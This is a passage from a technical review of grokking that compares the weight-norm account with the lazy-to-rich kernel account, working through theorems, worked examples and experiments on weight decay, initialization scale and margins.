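Misalignment therefore produces grokking only when the initial features are bad enough for the lazy solution to fail but the target is still learnable from the available data. With more data, the network could learn targets it had previously failed to learn, first after a delay and then without one. However, when the experimenters chose lower-ranked eigenvectors as the training set grew, the network still could not learn some targets.

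This is strong evidence that alignment matters separately from the starting norm. The network, its multiplier and its initialization did not depend on which eigenvector supplied the labels, so the starting norm can't explain the three outcomes. Another experiment is harder to interpret. When they added a small part of the known solution to the polynomial model's random starting weights, the early rise in test loss disappeared. The addition improved the initial alignment, as intended, but also started the network closer to the answer.

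### What Kumar and colleagues say about norm

Kumar and colleagues agree that large initial weights can induce grokking. They think this happens because large weights approximately linearize the network, which slows feature learning, and not because generalizing solutions always have smaller norms. They call weight norm "not inherently fundamental" and treat it as one of several ways to control laziness. In their polynomial task, varying the initial weight scale changed the learning curves in much the same way as varying a.

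Kumar and colleagues also accept much of what Varma and colleagues say about competing circuits. The memorizing circuit corresponds to lazy training and the generalizing circuit to rich training, and both groups hold that memorization is stronger at first. They disagree about why the network changes from one to the other. Varma and colleagues explain the change by efficiency. Kumar and colleagues argue against this explanation by citing two tasks in which the weight norm rises as the network groks.

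### Weight decay and the changing kernel

If norm only matters through laziness, the account must still explain why weight decay so often shortens the delay. Kumar and colleagues tentatively suggest that weight decay forces the NTK to change. Their intuition is that a network can stay lazy only if its weights move in a coordinated way that leaves its slopes almost unchanged, and weight decay disturbs that coordination by shrinking every weight regardless of its role. Boursier and colleagues similarly interpret weight decay as triggering or speeding up the transition from lazy to rich training.

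For support, Kumar and colleagues cite a theorem from Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with $L_2$ regularization*. It concerns infinitely wide homogeneous networks of degree L and relies on a conjecture about how wide networks behave. Under weight decay, it says, the NTK obeys

K(t) = K(0) e^(−2(L−1)λt)

The exponent follows from homogeneity. Multiplying every weight by c multiplies the slopes by c^(L−1) and their products, which make up the NTK, by c^(2(L−1)). The kernel therefore shrinks as it would if every weight were multiplied by e^(−λt).

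The theorem doesn't establish the feature learning that the lazy-to-rich account requires. The kernel's eigenvalues all shrink by the same factor and its eigenvectors don't change, so the kernel is only rescaled. In the infinitely wide limit with squared error, the network's outputs on the training set also eventually decay to zero. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari found that a wide but finite network departed from this prediction late in training, so its features could have changed, but their theorem doesn't show that the change would favour the target.

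Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, propose a mechanism that could produce such a change. In a homogeneous network trained with squared error, decay pulls the output towards zero at rate Lλ, while training pulls it towards the target at a rate given by the eigenvalue γ. (Here λ is measured relative to the scale of the training loss.) If the kernel is fixed, the two balance when the unfitted share of the target along an eigenvector is

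Lλ / (γ + Lλ)

With L = 2 and λ = 0.001, about 2% of the target remains unfitted where γ = 0.1, compared with half where γ = 0.002. So weight decay leaves the largest relative errors in the directions that the current features represent worst.

These errors then change the kernel. For a two-layer network, Pracher and colleagues track Λ, the NTK's strength along one direction that the target uses. Decay reduces Λ at the rate 2λΛ, while the remaining error increases it. Along directions that the target doesn't use, no such error opposes the decay, so the kernel weakens. The kernel therefore turns towards the target as well as shrinking. The model predicts a shorter delay when Λ starts larger, which agrees with the effect of alignment in the eigenvector experiment. It also predicts that very strong decay can keep Λ too low for the network ever to generalize.

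The growth of Λ depends on the assumption that correcting the output in a direction strengthens the kernel in that direction, which homogeneity doesn't guarantee. The reduced model also ignores interactions between directions. But Pracher and colleagues did observe the expected kind of change in a two-layer ReLU network learning addition modulo 97. After they divided out the kernel's overall size, periodic patterns suited to modular addition grew stronger between updates 3,000 and 20,000. Training accuracy had already levelled off for much of that time.

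The timing of grokking is less informative. Kumar and colleagues argue that their account "exactly predicts" how weight decay affects the delay, because the NTK changes at a rate proportional to λ. Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 small networks with different learning rates and decay strengths and found that, among those that grokked, the delay depended on 1/(ηλ) as expected. But they point out that linear models with fixed features can follow the same rule, as the three-weight example above does. The rule suggests that decay controls the pace, but it doesn't show whether decay acts by changing features.

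Kumar and colleagues also tested weight decay against laziness directly, in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. With the multiplier a = 0.5 and weight decay λ = 1, generalization came late. Raising λ to 5 removed the delay, and raising a to 1.4 then brought it back, as expected if decay and the multiplier have opposite effects on feature learning. But the transformer was trained with cross-entropy and AdamW. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) found in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* that under those conditions the multiplier's effect is entangled with those of learning rate and weight decay, so the restored delay may not come from laziness alone.

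### Whether the weight-norm account has its own version of alignment

A norm threshold alone has no counterpart to kernel-target alignment. It could be set at a different value for each of the three eigenvector targets, but it would not explain why the values differ. However, Liu and colleagues let the critical norm depend on the representation. They argue that when the task is addition with p numbers, a network with a good representation has on the order of p cases to classify, while one with a random representation has on the order of p². The random representation therefore needs a larger norm.

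Liu and colleagues explored this dependence with a small network that adds two numbers. Each number has a vector, and a decoder network receives the sum of the two vectors and produces the answer. The vectors lie in order along a line in the best representation and are random in the worst. They mixed these two representations in different proportions, kept each mixture fixed, and trained the decoder at a range of norms. The training loss depended only weakly on the mixture, whereas the test loss depended on it strongly. In a similar experiment on the full MNIST dataset, they mixed the raw images with artificial ones that revealed the label, and neither loss changed much. They concluded that raw images are already a nearly adequate representation, and that this is why networks don't normally grok on MNIST.

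The mixture proportion plays much the same role as alignment does in Kumar and colleagues' account. Both accounts predict dramatic grokking when a network must replace poor features, and little or none when its initial features are good enough. Alignment is easier to use for prediction because researchers can calculate it from the labels and an untrained network. To use the mixture proportion, they must know a good representation in advance, and none is available for an arbitrary eigenvector target.

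Adding representation also changes the weight-norm account. In Liu and colleagues' analysis of the addition network, weight decay first reduces the norm until the training loss begins to rise. The norm and the representation then change together until the network generalizes. They say that on such tasks a bad representation gives test accuracy no better than guessing, so reducing the decoder's norm cannot end the delay unless the representation also improves.

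## The case that they are one account

Kumar and colleagues treat large initial weights as one of several ways to make a network lazy. In a homogeneous network, a short calculation gives an exact relation between starting norm and laziness. It also shows how far the critical norm must move when an experimenter changes the output multiplier instead of the weights. (Here and below, steps without a named source are direct calculations from the definitions, not results from a paper.)

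### When norm and laziness coincide

Let u be a standard set of initial weights, so that training starts from w₀ = cu. Suppose the network is homogeneous of degree L and its initial output is zero. Write the weights later in training as c(u + δ), where δ is the change relative to the starting scale. The output is then

a f(c(u + δ), x) = a c^L f(u + δ, x) ≈ a c^L ∇f(u, x) · δ

The equality is the definition of homogeneity. The approximation is the first-order expansion around u, whose constant term is zero. If u and the slopes ∇f(u, x) are of order one, the network can fit targets of size s once

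‖δ‖ ≈ s / (a c^L)

The network's features change by roughly the same fraction as the weights. When s/(a c^L) is small, the network fits its data before its features have changed much, so the inverse, a c^L/s, is a measure of laziness.

In a two-layer ReLU network (L = 2) with a = s = 1, a relative change of 1% in the weights is enough to fit the targets at c = 10, so the features barely change. At c = 1, the required change is of order one, so the linear approximation fails and the features have to change.

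The criterion κ of Chizat and colleagues gives the same answer. The slopes of the output grow as a c^(L−1) and its curvature as a c^(L−2). With an initial output of zero, κ is therefore proportional to

s · a c^(L−2) / (a c^(L−1))² = s / (a c^L)

Among networks with the same architecture and the same a, s and u, the measure depends only on c, and so only on the starting norm. Ranking these networks by norm gives the same order as ranking them by laziness. In this case, "weights too large" and "lazy" describe the same starting condition.

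### An output multiplier as a change of weights

Homogeneity also turns an output multiplier into a change of weights:

a f(w, x) = f(a^(1/L) w, x)

With L = 2, a network with multiplier 100 computes the same function as a network with no multiplier and weights ten times as large.

The two networks also stay matched during gradient descent if the experimenter rescales the learning rate and weight decay. Let v = a^(1/L) w. The loss gradient with respect to w is a^(1/L) times the gradient with respect to v, and any change in w changes v by a^(1/L) times as much. A gradient step on w with learning rate η is therefore a step on v with learning rate a^(2/L)η. Weight decay must shrink w and v by the same fraction, ηλ, so the matching decay strength for v is λ/a^(2/L). In the example with a = 100 and L = 2, the network without a multiplier needs 100 times the learning rate and 1/100 the decay strength.

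The critical norm must then depend on a. If a network without a multiplier generalizes best near norm w_c, adding the multiplier moves the same functions to norms smaller by a factor of a^(1/L), and the critical norm becomes

a^(−1/L) w_c

Suppose a two-layer network has a critical norm of 20 and starts at that norm. Raising the multiplier a from 1 to 100 lowers the critical norm to 2, so the same initial weights are now ten times too large. The weight-norm account therefore predicts a delay after the change in a, even though the starting norm is the same. In a homogeneous network, a delay produced by the multiplier is by itself consistent with the account and refutes only the simpler claim that the same raw norm is critical for every a.

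In Kumar and colleagues' polynomial model, the norm at which the variance error vanishes similarly falls as 1/√a. This is the rule for L = 2, the degree of the quadratic part of the output.

When weight decay is present, their learning-rate correction also weakens it, because dividing η by a² divides the decay per step, ηλ, by a². Unless the experimenter raises λ to compensate, a larger multiplier can lengthen the delay simply by slowing the decay.

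### How long the kernel phase lasts

The quantity a c^L/s measures laziness at the start of training. Lyu and colleagues' analysis lets us follow laziness through the kernel phase, when the network predicts like a kernel method, which lasts until about (ln c)/λ. They let c go to infinity while λ shrinks as a fixed power of 1/c.

The usual analysis of lazy training assumes that the weights stay close to where they started. Here decay moves them a long way, so Lyu and colleagues compare the weights w(t) with c e^(−λt) u, the weights that decay alone would produce. For squared error, they prove that the relative distance between the two is at most of order

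1 / (c e^(−λt))^L

throughout the kernel phase. This is s/(a c^L) with a = s = 1 and the current weight scale in place of the initial one.

For c = 100 and L = 2, and ignoring constant factors, the formula gives these values:

| Time, as a share of (ln c)/λ | Weight scale | Relative change in direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.0001 |
| 1/4 | 32 | 0.001 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 3/4 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
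| 1 | 1 | Of order one |

Halfway through, the weights have lost 90% of their norm, but their direction has changed by only about 1%. Most of the shrinking happens during the kernel phase.

In regression with very large c, the network makes nearly the same predictions at 10% of (ln c)/λ as at 90%, although the norm falls a long way between the two. At some time shortly after the kernel phase, the weights come close to satisfying the first-order conditions for this problem:

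minimize ½‖w‖² subject to f(w, xᵢ) = yᵢ for every training example

These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions. Under mild assumptions, every solution of the problem meets them, but other points may meet them too, so the theorem does not guarantee that training finds the smallest possible norm.

For binary classification with labels +1 and −1, the kernel phase leads to the max-margin classifier on the initial NTK features, which is the linear classifier that separates the training examples by the widest gap. Afterwards the direction of the weights approaches a KKT point of a similar problem, with the constraint yᵢ f(w, xᵢ) ≥ 1. The proven lower bound on the length of the kernel phase is slightly smaller than for regression, because larger outputs keep reducing the loss and require a larger change in direction.

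Larger initial weights widen the gap between fitting and generalizing by making the network fit sooner and generalize later. In the regression proof, the time to fit the data scales as c^(−2(L−1)). With L = 2, a network with initial weights ten times as large fits the data about 100 times sooner under gradient flow, but takes ln(10)/λ longer to leave the kernel phase. The network also keeps fitting the data as its weights shrink. At time (ln c)/λ, the bound on its training loss is still only of order λ², even though the NTK has become much weaker.

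These results support a causal chain in which decay lowers the norm, the lower norm ends lazy training, and new features follow, but not the stricter claim that the falling norm *is* the change of features. In the example, the weight scale falls from 100 to about 1 and the NTK shrinks roughly 10,000-fold, but the NTK's pattern changes little until near the end. In the regression theorem, the norm already has a bound independent of c when the kernel phase ends. The features therefore change mostly after the norm has reached its final order of magnitude.

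### The two formulas for the delay

Liu and colleagues' formula for the delay was ln(‖w₀‖/w_c)/λ. It agrees exactly with (ln c)/λ if the critical norm equals the norm of u. The theorem gives a reason for a threshold near that value, since it is where a c^L/s falls to about one when a = s = 1. For other values of a and s, the same calculation puts the threshold at

‖u‖ (s/a)^(1/L)

If the critical norm has some other value, the two formulas differ by a fixed amount, ln(‖u‖/w_c)/λ. This amount matters little when c is enormous, but it can be the whole delay at ordinary scales. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on modular addition with standard weights, so c = 1 and (ln c)/λ = 0. Yet training accuracy reached 100% by about 10⁶ steps, while test accuracy jumped only at about 10⁷.

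With η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, one unit of 1/(ηλ) is 5 million steps, so the jump came after about two units. Over that time, decay alone would reduce the norm to about one-seventh of its starting value. The standard weights probably started well above any critical norm. A standard initialization therefore doesn't guarantee that a c^L/s is close to one, because the constants left out of the measure can be large.

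### When the transition helps and when it harms

The theorems describe which solution the network finds in each phase, but whether either solution generalizes depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues worked out both solutions for the squared-weight model, also called a diagonal linear network. If all the weights start equal, the initial NTK features are the inputs, up to sign and a constant factor, so the kernel phase finds the linear classifier with the widest gap for a given sum of squared coefficients. The later phase, if training solves its problem completely, finds the one with the widest gap for a given sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which favours classifiers that use few inputs.

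When only k of d inputs matter, their bounds imply that the early classifier needs on the order of kd examples to generalize and the later one k² log d. For the run that grokked, with k = 3 and d = 100,000, these are 300,000 and about 100, leaving out constants. The run used 256 training examples, which is between the two, as the prediction of delayed generalization requires.

To produce misgrokking, Lyu and colleagues drew data from a Gaussian distribution and separated the two classes by an empty band 25 units wide along a randomly chosen direction. The gap was wide enough for the early classifier to generalize from only 32 training examples. But a random direction generally involves many inputs, so the later bias toward using few inputs suited the data poorly and ruined test accuracy.

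Misgrokking does not favour either account, because both make grokking depend on the task. The weight-norm account requires low-norm solutions to suit the task, while the lazy-to-rich account requires the learned features to suit it better than the initial ones.

A second experiment used regression to complete a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries, with every product divided by 97². The model represents the table as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are square matrices of weights, so L = 2. In the theoretical version, both matrices start as c times the identity matrix. To first order, each entry then depends on weights that it shares only with its mirror image across the diagonal. Fitting an entry therefore affects only that entry and its mirror image, and the kernel solution fills every other unobserved position with zero.

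The smallest-norm solution instead tends to be a low-rank matrix, whose rows are combinations of a few basic patterns. For example, a multiplication table has rank one because every row is a multiple of the same list of numbers. Lyu and colleagues observed that the training loss reached its minimum after about 10 steps, while the test loss dropped only after about a million.

With c = 10, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001, (ln c)/(ηλ) is about 230,000 steps. The observed drop took roughly four times as many steps. The formula gets the order of magnitude nearly right, which is reasonable for a result that is exact only as c goes to infinity. A proof for this model also shows that gradient flow eventually recovers the table approximately, if the starting matrices include a small random perturbation and the training set contains enough entries. This is stronger than the general theorem, which only guarantees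 a KKT point.

### Whether norm minimization needs a lazy start

The kernel phase in these theorems depends on very large initial weights. Boursier and colleagues' theorem doesn't require them, because it keeps the initial weights fixed and lets only λ approach zero. In that limit, training first reaches a solution that fits the data and then drifts towards smaller norms.

The theorem assumes that the training loss is smooth and that training without weight decay stays bounded. It also assumes that the stationary points training reaches lie on a smooth surface of local minima, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction leading off this surface. It does not require a homogeneous network, large weights or a nearly constant NTK.

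The theorem therefore applies even without a lazy first phase. A network that learns features while fitting its data was never lazy, but it can still slowly minimize its norm afterward. The same can happen in linear regression, which meets the theorem's assumptions but is always lazy because its features never change.

Boursier and colleagues describe the two phases as leading first to a lazy solution and then to a rich one. This reading is plausible when the initial weights are large, but it goes beyond what the theorem proves. It also leaves out a difference in timing. In their analysis, norm minimization takes over at a time of order ln(1/λ), soon after the network has fitted its data. In the analysis by Lyu and colleagues, the kernel phase lasts until about (ln c)/λ.

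With λ = 0.001 and c = 100, again ignoring constants, these times are about 7 and 4,600. A network with large initial weights would therefore keep using its initial features for a long part of the norm-minimizing phase, and feature learning would begin only later in that phase.

Boursier and colleagues show that, for small λ, the final weights lie close to KKT points of the problem of minimizing the norm on the surface of stationary points. If the slow drift leads to a strict local minimum of the norm, training also ends close to that minimum. The earlier theorem, by Lyu and colleagues, establishes only that the weights approach a KKT point at some time shortly after the kernel phase. It does not cover what happens later.

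Their experiments show the norm and the solution changing together. In one, they generated a 20 × 20 matrix of rank three and trained two factor matrices on half of its entries, with λ = 0.001. By about time 1, the model fitted the observed entries. The matrix it had learned had large singular values, which measure the strengths of its independent patterns. Later, all but three of these values decayed towards zero, and the other three approached their correct values. By about time 10⁴, the model had recovered the original matrix.

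In another experiment, a ReLU network with 100 hidden units learned a function of one variable from ten points. It fitted the points almost at once, but it took until about time 10⁵ to reach a much simpler function, with few kinks and a smaller norm.

Neither experiment directly tests the theorem. ReLU networks are not smooth enough to meet its assumptions, and the analysis of matrix completion uses larger factor matrices than the experiment does and excludes degenerate points. The experiments are also weak evidence about laziness, because they track the losses, the norm and the learned solution, which do not show how far the NTK changed during the first phase.

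### The weight-to-target ratio

A small linear network gives an exact version of the laziness measure. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should first try to explain training phenomena with models that keep the layers of a neural network but leave out its nonlinear units. One of their models has m hidden units, each with an incoming weight pᵢ and an outgoing weight qᵢ, and learns to multiply a number x by S:

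f(x) = (x/Z) Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ, with target Sx

The constant Z divides the output, so 1/Z plays the role of the multiplier a. Their weight-to-target ratio, written R here, is half the squared starting norm divided by ZS:

R = ‖w₀‖² / (2ZS)

This is a c^L/s for L = 2, apart from a constant that depends on u. Nam and colleagues find that a large R makes training lazy and a small R makes it rich.

The model can be followed all the way to the fitted solution. Suppose every weight starts at +1 or −1 and the initial output is zero. Half the units then contribute in the direction of the target and half against it. Training without decay multiplies each helpful contribution by a factor γ and divides each opposing one by γ, where

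γ = 1/R + √(1 + 1/R²)

At R = 100, γ is about 1.01, so every contribution changes by about 1%. At R = 1, helpful contributions grow 2.4-fold and opposing ones shrink by the same factor. At R = 0.1, γ is about 20, and the helpful units dominate the network. Raising the weight scale from c = 1 to c = 10 raises R from 1 to 100, which reproduces the earlier contrast between an order-one change and a 1% change.

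The ratio also includes width. With weights of ±1, the squared starting norm is 2m. If Z = √m, the scaling behind the NTK limit, R is √m/S and grows with width. In a wide network, each unit then has to move very little because the required change in the output is spread over many units.

Nam and colleagues conclude that lowering the ratio should remove the delay in grokking, whether by using larger targets, smaller initial weights or a larger Z. As evidence from nonlinear networks, they cite Kumar and colleagues' experiments with the output multiplier. They attribute grokking to a poor initialization that leaves the network in the lazy regime.

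In this model, however, the network learns features without any fall in norm, although its starting norm helps determine how lazy it is. Training multiplies the squared norm by √(1 + 1/R²), which is always greater than one. At R = 1, the squared norm rises by 41% while the features change substantially.

### Where the identity breaks down

The measure a c^L/s ranks networks by norm only if they share the same starting direction u. For example, suppose a model has two weights and output w₁w₂, the target is 1, and the starting norm is 10. Training from (10, 0) is lazy because the output starts at zero and raising the second weight to about 0.1 fits the target. Training from (7.07, 7.07), which has the same norm, is not lazy because the output starts at 50 and gradient flow has to reduce both weights to 1, a fall of 86%.

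The two starts also differ in the balance between layers. Nam and colleagues point out that linear networks with balanced layers train nonlinearly even from large weights. This is consistent with the calculation above, which assumes an initial output of zero, because a linear network with large, exactly balanced weights always starts with a nonzero output. To see this, let W₁ and W₂ be the weight matrices of a two-layer linear network with output xᵀW₁W₂. Exact balance means W₁ᵀW₁ = W₂W₂ᵀ. If W₁W₂ is also zero, then (W₁ᵀW₁)² = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₂)W₂ᵀ = 0, which forces every weight to be zero.

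In the model of Nam and colleagues, a network with 10,000 hidden units, weights of ±1 and S = 1 has a starting norm of about 141. At that same norm, dividing the output by √m gives R = 100 and lazy training, and dividing it by m gives R = 1 and feature learning. A norm threshold measured at one width or output scaling therefore has to be corrected before it can be used at another.

The relation between a and c also requires every part of the output to scale by the same power of c. An output bias scales by c, while the rest of a two-layer ReLU network scales by c². Tanh units level off as their inputs grow, so their outputs don't scale by a fixed power of c. If a normalization layer follows a weight matrix, multiplying that matrix by c may leave the function unchanged, but an output multiplier still scales the output.

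Kumar and colleagues' polynomial model mixes two powers. Its hidden units compute h + (ε/2)h², and multiplying the weights by c turns this into

c [h + (cε/2)h²]

Raising the weight scale is therefore equivalent to raising both the output multiplier and ε by c. In their experiments, a larger multiplier lengthened the delay, but a larger ε improved the initial alignment and shortened the delay. Their finding that initial scale and multiplier have similar effects on this task is thus an empirical result that homogeneity does not guarantee.

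The theorems of Lyu et al. and Boursier et al. concern gradient flow, but many grokking experiments use Adam or AdamW. These optimizers divide each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its size, so multiplying all the gradients by a constant hardly changes the steps. For a homogeneous network of degree L trained with AdamW at learning rate η and weight decay λ, multiplying the output by a is still equivalent to using larger weights, but the matching learning rate is a^(1/L)η instead of a^(2/L)η, and the matching decay is λ/a^(1/L). Using the gradient-descent scaling with AdamW would therefore change the training speed as well as the laziness.

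A linearized network trained with Adam may also not reach the kernel regression solution, because Adam's updates do not follow the gradient of the loss. Liu and colleagues' student networks and Kumar and colleagues' transformer were both trained with Adam-family optimizers. For those experiments, a c^L/s is a useful guide to laziness, but the theorems don't establish when the lazy phase should end or which solution should follow it.

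## Grokking without weight decay and with a rising norm

When λ is zero, the delay predicted by the weight-norm account, ln(‖w₀‖/w_c)/λ, becomes infinite, so a network that has fitted its data should stay at the solution it has found. Liu and colleagues' student networks did so when trained without decay from doubled initial weights. But the account also allows for "explicit and/or implicit regularizations", the implicit kind being the training algorithm's own preference for certain solutions. So a network may grok at λ = 0, but its norm should still fall as it groks.

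Under the lazy-to-rich account, the weight norm can rise or fall during grokking. The account requires that the initial features suit the target badly and that enough training error remains to keep the weights moving. A network that groks without weight decay while its norm falls therefore fits both accounts. A rising norm seems to favour the lazy-to-rich account, and Kumar and colleagues use two such cases to argue that weight norm can't explain grokking in general.

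### Two networks learning modular addition

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97 with full-batch gradient descent, squared error and no regularization. The training set held 49% of the table, about 4,600 examples. The network has N hidden units and no biases, and it computes

f(x) = W₂(W₁x)² / (DN)

where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices of the two layers and the squaring applies to each hidden unit separately. D is the number of input coordinates, here 194, with 97 for each of the two numbers. The weights start as random draws with variance 1.

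The network fitted its training examples and generalized later. The test loss peaked just before grokking, and the norms of the weight matrices started to grow when grokking began, though not by much.

Gromov also gives a formula for weights that solve the task. Each hidden unit's weights are a cosine function of the input or output number, with phases chosen so that the units' contributions add up at the correct answer and nearly cancel elsewhere. Gradient descent found weights of approximately this form.

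The formula gives a rough estimate of the norm of a generalizing solution. As written, its output at the correct answer is 1/(2D) = 1/388, but the target is 1. The output grows as the cube of the weight scale, so every weight must be multiplied by about 7.3 to reach the target. Cosine weights have half the mean square of the random initial weights, so the resulting norm is 7.3/√2, or about five times the starting norm. A trained network can reach the target with a smaller norm by relying on fewer, larger units, which may be why the observed growth was modest. But if the critical norm is anywhere near the norm of this solution, the network started below it, and the weight-norm account predicts no delay.

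Gromov suggests that the network can eventually reduce its training loss further only by learning the right features. In runs that never generalized, the training loss levelled off. This explanation is close to the lazy-to-rich account, but the evidence for a lazy first phase is weak. The network divides its output by N, a scaling under which even very wide networks can learn features. In a run with AdamW, the weights became steadily more wave-like from the start of training, and did so faster around the time of grokking.

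Kumar and colleagues used a smaller version of the task, with modulus 23, 100 hidden units, a learning rate of 100 and squared error. They trained on 90% of the 529 pairs with plain gradient descent and no weight decay. This left only about 53 test pairs, so each accounts for nearly two percentage points of test accuracy. The network grokked while its weight norm rose, and other moduli from 13 to 31 gave similar learning curves. In their polynomial task, also trained without weight decay, the norm rose as the features came to match the target.

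### Why training raises the norm

Comparing the final norm with the starting norm is less informative than it looks, because fitting the data can raise the norm by itself. Take a homogeneous network of degree L, trained by gradient flow on half the squared error. Multiplying the weights by a common factor changes the output at a rate proportional to Lf, and it follows that

d‖w‖²/dt = 2L × average of (y − f)f

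with the average over the training examples. The norm rises while the outputs fall short of their targets in this average sense, and falls while they overshoot. If the outputs start near zero and approach their targets steadily, the norm must rise, whether the network is memorizing or generalizing.

For example, Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 113 with weight decay λ = 1. Its norm rose at first, peaked while the network was overfitting, then dropped below its starting value as the network generalized. In a run like this, the fall that matters to the weight-norm account begins at the peak. With somewhat weaker decay, the norm might have ended above its starting value, which would still be consistent with the account.

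The same equation limits what implicit regularization can do. When a homogeneous network is trained by gradient flow on squared error, the right-hand side is zero once the outputs match their targets, so the norm stops changing. Any later shrinkage must come from something else, such as finite step size, minibatch noise, or an optimizer like Adam.

### The molecule experiment

Liu and colleagues rely on implicit regularization to explain one of their results. They trained a graph network, which represents each molecule as atoms joined by bonds, to predict how easily an electric field distorts the molecule's electron cloud. They used data from QM9, a database of small molecules, and trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001 and no weight decay. With 200 training molecules and initial weights three times the standard size, the test loss dropped sharply around step 10,000, whereas with standard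 weights there was no delay.

The effect of the starting scale fits both accounts, but the late drop is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues infer from the drop that some implicit regularization was at work, though they don't show that the norm fell during the run. If any late improvement at λ = 0 counts as evidence of implicit regularization, then no such improvement could count against the weight-norm account. Recording the norm would test the inference. A falling norm would support it, and a rising norm would rule out this explanation of the drop.

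### A rising norm under cross-entropy

With cross-entropy, a rising norm is expected. Once a homogeneous network trained without weight decay classifies every training example correctly, the corresponding equation for d‖w‖²/dt has only positive terms, so gradient flow raises the norm for as long as training continues.

An example's margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The useful quantity here is the normalized margin, which is the smallest margin in the training set divided by ‖w‖^L. It doesn't change when all the weights are multiplied by the same positive factor.

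Suppose a network with L = 2 has norm 10 and a smallest margin of 5, so its normalized margin is 5/10² = 0.05. Later its norm is 20 and its smallest margin is 40, so its normalized margin is 40/20² = 0.1. The norm has doubled, but the new weights could be scaled down to a norm of about 7.1 and still have a margin of 5, so the network has become more efficient in the sense of Varma and colleagues. A rising norm under cross-entropy is therefore not evidence against their account.

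Lyu and colleagues tested whether this process can produce grokking. They cite earlier theory showing that gradient descent on homogeneous networks approaches the first-order conditions for the largest normalized margin even without weight decay. They repeated their modular addition experiment with λ = 0, using 1,024 hidden units and 40% of the table for training. Progress at a constant learning rate would have been too slow to observe, so they divided the learning rate by the current loss. Each step therefore covers more training time as the loss shrinks.

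Without weight decay, the network fitted its training data quickly, but its test accuracy climbed from about 0 to 100% only as training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates, went from 10^100 to 10^10,000. With weight decay, the same network's test accuracy had jumped sharply at around 10 million steps. Lyu and colleagues point out that convergence to the largest margin is extremely slow even in linear classification.

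The norm must have risen a lot during this climb. Late in training the loss falls roughly as 1/t, so the smallest margin grows roughly as ln t, and ln t increased 100-fold. With L = 2 and an unchanged normalized margin, the norm would have grown tenfold. If the normalized margin rose, the norm grew less. But unless the normalized margin rose enormously, the network's norm was still several times larger when it generalized than when it began to improve.

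The experiment shows that late generalization does not require weight decay. It also shows that, at least in this network, margin growth under plain gradient descent is too slow to explain an ordinary grokking run.

### Norms other than the Euclidean one

A training algorithm can also be biased toward solutions that are small in some other sense. *Why Do You Grok?* adds a tiny penalty on the largest weight to gradient descent, to imitate a bias that earlier work had found in Adam. The largest weight can fall while the Euclidean norm rises. For example, if the weights change from (3, 0, 0, 0) to (2, 2, 2, 2), the largest weight falls from 3 to 2 and the Euclidean norm rises from 3 to 4.

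According to *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026), Notsawo and colleagues (2025) extend explanations based on regularization to preferences for sparse and low-rank solutions, and find that a falling Euclidean norm is not a universal sign of generalization. Such results weaken the case for a critical Euclidean norm, but not the broader idea that training slowly moves towards a simpler solution.

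### A model in which the useful feature starts weak

Gning and Dohmatob solve a model that groks without weight decay and doesn't depend on any hidden preference for small weights. Each example has a label y of +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, equals σy, where σ is a small number, so it always reveals the label but only faintly. The other d inputs, the nuisance features z, are random numbers unrelated to the label. The model predicts

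f(x) = uv · (core feature) + w · z

and gradient flow trains u, v and the vector w on squared error. Let θ = σuv be the core feature's contribution to the prediction. The model is perfect when θ = 1 and w = 0.

With n training examples and d slightly below n, the nuisance features can nearly fit the labels by chance, and their weights w quickly adjust to do so. The core feature grows slowly because u and v start small and σ is small. The training error that the nuisance features can't remove, a fraction of about 1 − d/n, drives this growth. As θ grows, the nuisance weights have less left to fit and shrink in proportion to 1 − θ. Test accuracy depends only on the ratio θ/‖w‖.

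One of the paper's experiments used n = 400, d = 360 and σ = 0.01. The nuisance features alone should classify about 99.9% of the training examples correctly. If θ starts at 0.001 and u = v, the theory gives these values for λ = 0:

| Stage | θ | u² + v² | ‖w‖² | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance features fitted | 0.001 | 0.2 | 9 | 50% |
| Generalization target reached | 0.83 | 166 | 0.26 | 95% |
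| End of training | 1 | 200 | 0 | 100% |

Reaching 95% takes about 4,250 time units, while the nuisance weights settle much sooner. The squared norm of all the weights rises from about 9 to 200. The norm of the nuisance weights falls to zero without any penalty on their size, because the growing core feature leaves them less to fit.

Smaller initial weights in this model make the delay longer. Halving u and v divides the starting value of θ by four and adds about 690 units to the delay. This contradicts the idea that grokking always comes from initial weights that are too large, and it fits poorly with the lazy-to-rich account if laziness just means large initial weights. The order of events still resembles that account, because the model first uses features available at the start and later strengthens a better one. Gning and Dohmatob note the resemblance but don't identify the two stages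 with a change in the NTK.

Weight decay lengthens the delay here, and in the experiment with n = 400 and d = 360, λ = 0.001 was enough to prevent the model from reaching 95% test accuracy.

However, the model is a limited counterexample, because with d below n the nuisance features can't fit the training labels exactly. The only interpolating solution is the one that generalizes, so no constraint on the norm is needed to rule out a memorizing one. If d is larger than n, a memorizing solution exists, and training without decay stops there, as the weight-norm account predicts. Test accuracy then stays near chance.

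Adding weight decay wouldn't help in that case unless the model could use the core feature with a smaller norm. With n = 400 and d = 800, the smallest memorizing solution has a squared norm of about n/(d − n) = 1, compared with 2/σ = 200 for the solution that uses only the core feature, so decay favours memorization. The norm can therefore still determine which interpolating solution this model reaches, but that solution may be the memorizing one.

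### The fair comparison under squared error

Kumar and colleagues argue against circuit efficiency by saying that their generalizing solution has a higher norm than "the memorizing solution the network started in". But a network starts with random weights, which don't fit the training data and so aren't a memorizing solution. A test of circuit efficiency has to compare the norms of a generalizing solution and a memorizing solution that both fit the training data.

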